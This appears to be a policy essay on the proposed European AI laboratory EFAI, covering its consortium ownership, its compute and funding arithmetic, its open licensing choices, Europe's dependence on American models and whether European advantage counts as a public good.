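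EUROPA will have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. A model with nearly six times as many parameters as Apertus may therefore need much less than six times the computing. EUROPA's size alone is poor evidence that it will match the best models.

Another concern in the newsletter is that the EU has chosen only one winner and has no fallback if it fails. This is a reasonable risk to take to concentrate scarce computing power on one large model, though the gigafactory programme does the opposite by spreading its money over seven sites.

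### The laboratory and its owners

The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes EFAI as a way to combine public computing capacity with private investment. The news site Libnanews gives the fullest account of how this would work.

The states would first create a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal body through which EU countries can run a joint digital project. It would hold their computing time and any capacity made available at European level. Other countries could join. The Commission has promised to help with the application.

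The consortium would own the laboratory, which would be a non-profit European company. The laboratory would hire researchers, choose projects and divide computing time among them. It would take on work that is too big for a university team and too far from a product for most investors.

An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for sharing out public computing. Its members include Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network and the physicist Marylou Gabrié. The scientists and entrepreneurs on it do not represent their employers.

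EFAI's founders want to go beyond chatbots to models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. A model of the physical world might predict what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls one out. Engineers could use it to compare ways of moving the boxes without breaking any in the process.

These are only broad directions, because the future director will set the first programmes. The directions do not include safety research, which is a strange gap for a public laboratory, since companies may underfund such work.

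The announcement does not specify how much each company will contribute, how much of that will be cash, or which sites will provide the computing hours. Each state's contribution has not yet been decided, according to Paperjam's *IA*. The organisers plan to name more contributors when the laboratory starts work in the second quarter of 2027.

### What 11,400 chips and €160 million a year can do

The seven states are considering whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, which equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. The French company Mistral has 13,800 GPUs in a single data centre near Paris. Elon Musk's xAI had 200,000 in one cluster in March 2025, enough to use EFAI's entire yearly allowance in three weeks.

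But 11,400 GPUs are still a lot for a research laboratory. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, as in the earlier example for MAGIC's compute cap, the yearly allowance would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, enough to train Apertus about 23 times. Five years' allowance would total about 7 × 10²⁶, still below Forethought's threshold for one training run.

Whether the states provide their GPU hours in one place or on separate machines matters almost as much as how many hours they provide. With all 11,400 GPUs in one place, a training run the size of Apertus would take about 16 days. If each of the seven countries reserved an equal share on its own machine, a team using one machine would need about 112 days. The split would hardly matter for many small experiments, but it would greatly delay a team that wanted to test whether a new method still worked on a large model.

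Even if the laboratory pays nothing for these hours, they may displace other research. The states plan to reserve time on public machines, some of which other scientists already use. If the machines are full, each hour reserved for EFAI is unavailable for work such as climate modelling or battery design.

Companies have pledged €800 million over five years. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the pledge to the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The pledge averages €160 million a year, about what Amazon plans to spend on capital projects every seven hours in 2026. Part of the pledge will come as computing time and engineering help.

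The LUMI-AI supercomputer in Finland will cost €387.8 million, including maintenance, according to IT-Online's *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (2026). Even if companies paid their pledges entirely in cash, EFAI would need almost two and a half years of pledges to buy one.

Researchers are more affordable. If each cost €250,000 a year, including support staff and travel, 200 would cost €50 million a year. They could form perhaps 20 teams of ten, each trying a different approach on the states' computers. They could also build datasets and tests that a university group would struggle to maintain for five years. They could not train a model to compete with the newest ones from OpenAI or Anthropic, and EFAI would have trouble matching what those companies pay their best-known scientists.

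The French presidency puts the resources for EFAI's first phase at more than €1 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the offer of 500 million GPU-hours. If the total were only slightly above €1 billion, just over €200 million would be left after the company pledges. That is about €0.40 per GPU-hour, which seems very cheap for advanced chips. The total may leave out most of the hours because the states haven't agreed to provide them. Until they do, the company pledges are firmer than the computing offer, but nobody has said how much of those pledges is money.

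### Licences are the most important open question

EFAI's founders promise open science, but they also want researchers to start companies. Nobody has yet decided how the project's results, models and weights will be licensed, so it is unclear what outside universities and companies will be able to reuse.

Suppose an EFAI team finds a way to train a robot with a tenth of the usual data. It could publish a paper on the idea, which would help experts who have time to rebuild the system. If it also released its code and model weights, a small company in Portugal or Kenya could use them almost immediately, and so could Amazon, which has many more robots. The laboratory could instead give the team's own start-up an exclusive licence. European investors would probably like that best, but Europeans outside the start-up would then have to pay for a result that public computers had helped produce.

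Intermediate options include the two-year head start for SEMATECH's members and the confidentiality periods in the Genesis contracts. Given how long Celera's brief control held back research, EFAI should keep any delay short and set it in advance.

A good default would be to publish everything that depends on public computing time, as Apertus's makers did, and let the start-ups compete by turning it into products. Some investors would refuse to fund ideas that anyone could copy. But companies often succeed because of their engineering, customers or data, and an investor who needs a monopoly on the research could pay for it privately. The laboratory would need an exception for dangerous results, and whoever applies it should not own shares in a start-up that would benefit from secrecy.

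The rules also have to cover the donors. If AMD's engineers write software for an EFAI project, the company may want to own it, or to make it work best on AMD chips. AMD will also supply LUMI-AI's processors, and EFAI could become tied to its donor's products, much like the Genesis Mission. This need not be a problem if EFAI's software also runs on competing chips. The states should put that condition in the contracts before they accept the gift.

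### Three ways to avoid dependence

European governments want to depend less on foreign AI. They could build a frontier laboratory, look for better methods, or negotiate more reliable access to American models.

The think tank estimates that a European frontier laboratory would cost at least €10 billion a year. The EU could afford this, since it is willing to put €10 billion of public money into gigafactories. But it would have to fund one laboratory for years and tell most member states that the chips would be elsewhere. Anton Leicht's coalition would bring in Canada and Australia, which would spread the cost but add more governments that want something in return.

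The 54, a coalition of scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, is lobbying EU leaders to reserve large sums for AI in the 2028–2034 budget, according to Paperjam's *Buck et Tluszcz réclament plus d’ambition européenne dans l’IA*. Even if it succeeds, staying at the frontier may cost much more by the time that budget starts in 2028.

A European frontier model would also need foreign chips. The Commission signed letters of intent for the gigafactories with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies. Agence Europe reports that Virkkunen wants the sites' majority owners to be European. European ownership would protect a data centre from closure by a foreign company, but not from an American decision to stop selling it new chips.

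EFAI's founders have chosen to work on alternatives to today's approach, which makes sense for a laboratory with little money. If today's approach runs into limits, a few hundred people working on other methods could matter more than another imitation of ChatGPT. Companies may also neglect ideas that need five years to mature.

If EFAI found a method that cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, its 11,400 GPUs could do the work of 114,000, which is still well short of the xAI cluster in 2025. If EFAI published the method, xAI could use it too and would be as far ahead as before. If EFAI kept it secret, it would no longer be an open laboratory, and researchers who left for other jobs would take the idea with them anyway.

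A breakthrough could still help Europe in areas where computing power matters less, such as factory robots or scientific instruments, because local companies could work closely with the people who made it. It could also help everyone by making AI cheaper or easier to understand. But new methods alone would not give European governments control over the most capable systems.

Buying access is the cheapest option for most hospitals and companies, and it gives them the best models now. But the United States' suspension of foreign access to Fable 5 gives European ministers good reason to doubt that they can rely on buying access. In Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), von der Leyen says the United States and China have both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and she wants Europe to invest where dependence is riskiest.

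Keeping a European model as a backup could be much cheaper than replacing American AI altogether. A hospital could use an American model for most work and keep an open European one on its own computers in case of another suspension. The backup could be a year or two behind, as long as it could handle appointments and laboratory results. EUROPA would be useful for this even if it doesn't match the best models, and Apertus already offers something similar on a smaller scale. A supply contract that guaranteed several months' notice before a shutdown would also help, though a company couldn't promise to honour it if its own government ordered an immediate shutdown.

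A mix of the second and third options looks best for the money Europe has committed so far. EFAI should get enough time to try unusual ideas while ministers negotiate access and maintain open backups. The case for a European frontier laboratory gets stronger if American restrictions become frequent, because two-year-old backups would not help much against threats such as new AI-assisted cyber attacks.

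### Is European advantage a public good?

At the end of the Paris conference, President Emmanuel Macron said of AI, "we can win this race and we want to win this race". Trump says much the same about America. If part of the problem with AI is that states treat it as a race, a European consortium that exists to win adds another competitor.

Europe's leaders would answer that sovereignty gives citizens some control over technology they depend on. French voters can remove a French government that shuts off a hospital's AI system, but not an American government that does the same. Smaller countries might also be safer with three suppliers than with two, particularly if the third publishes its work. These are good reasons to have an independent option but weaker reasons to try to get ahead, because being able to refuse bad terms requires much less than being first.

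Competitiveness is harder to defend as a public good. When a European company takes a customer from an American one, its workers benefit and its government collects more tax, but people elsewhere may be no better off. More people benefit if competition lowers prices or produces a new treatment. A project can serve both aims for years without having to choose between them, as SEMATECH did.

If EFAI developed a test that detects whether a model is deceiving its users, it would have to choose between publishing it and giving it only to European companies. If it published the test, American and Chinese laboratories could use it for free to make their systems safer. If it restricted the test, European companies could advertise safer products than their competitors. EFAI would publish the test if its aim were the public good, but might not if its aim were European advantage. The founders' statements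 about open science suggest that it would publish, but the licences EFAI chooses will be better evidence of their aims.

Military use raises the same question. Digi24's *Opt giganți industriali se aliază pentru a câștiga cursa AI* reports that eight large companies presented separate projects at the conference, including a business to design chips for cars, aircraft, robots and defence systems. Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata* reports that nineteen EU states are also planning a joint industrial AI project that lists defence among its sectors. None of these projects is part of EFAI. But EFAI's seven founding countries all have armies, and a model that predicts how objects move could guide a drone as well as a warehouse robot.

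The states could copy CERN's ban on military work. With Russia at war in Ukraine, Poland and Finland may reasonably refuse, and European voters might agree with them. In that case the founders should say that defence is one of the laboratory's purposes, so that researchers know before they join.

### What state ownership would settle

EFAI lacks the computing power to reach the frontier of general-purpose AI, and its founders have mostly chosen other goals. It has a better chance of leading in a narrower area, such as models of the physical world, though frontier AI companies could overtake it there if the area became profitable.

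The ownership plan is stronger because private investors would not own the laboratory and so could not sell it. In April 2026, Canada's Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that many people had hoped would give Europe some independence. The seven states could prevent such a sale. OpenAI's first structure also kept investors out, but OpenAI had no government to provide more computers when it needed them.

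Public ownership leaves open who makes the decisions, and the founders have yet to write the consortium's voting rules. Like the members of a CERN for AI, they will have to choose between equal votes and votes weighted by computing time. The committee can give scientific advice, but citizens will again have a say only through their governments. The founders could easily add a few members of the public to the committee and give them the right to see and comment on licences before the laboratory signs them.

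How long EFAI lasts depends on whether the states turn their announcement into law. The company pledges last five years, and a country that has only promised to study a contribution can withdraw without breaking its promise. France will elect a new president in spring 2027, just as the laboratory is due to open, and Macron can't run again. His successor could drop the project more easily if it is still mainly an announcement than if it has statutes, reserved computing time and researchers already at work. The founders therefore have about four months to make as much of it binding as they can.
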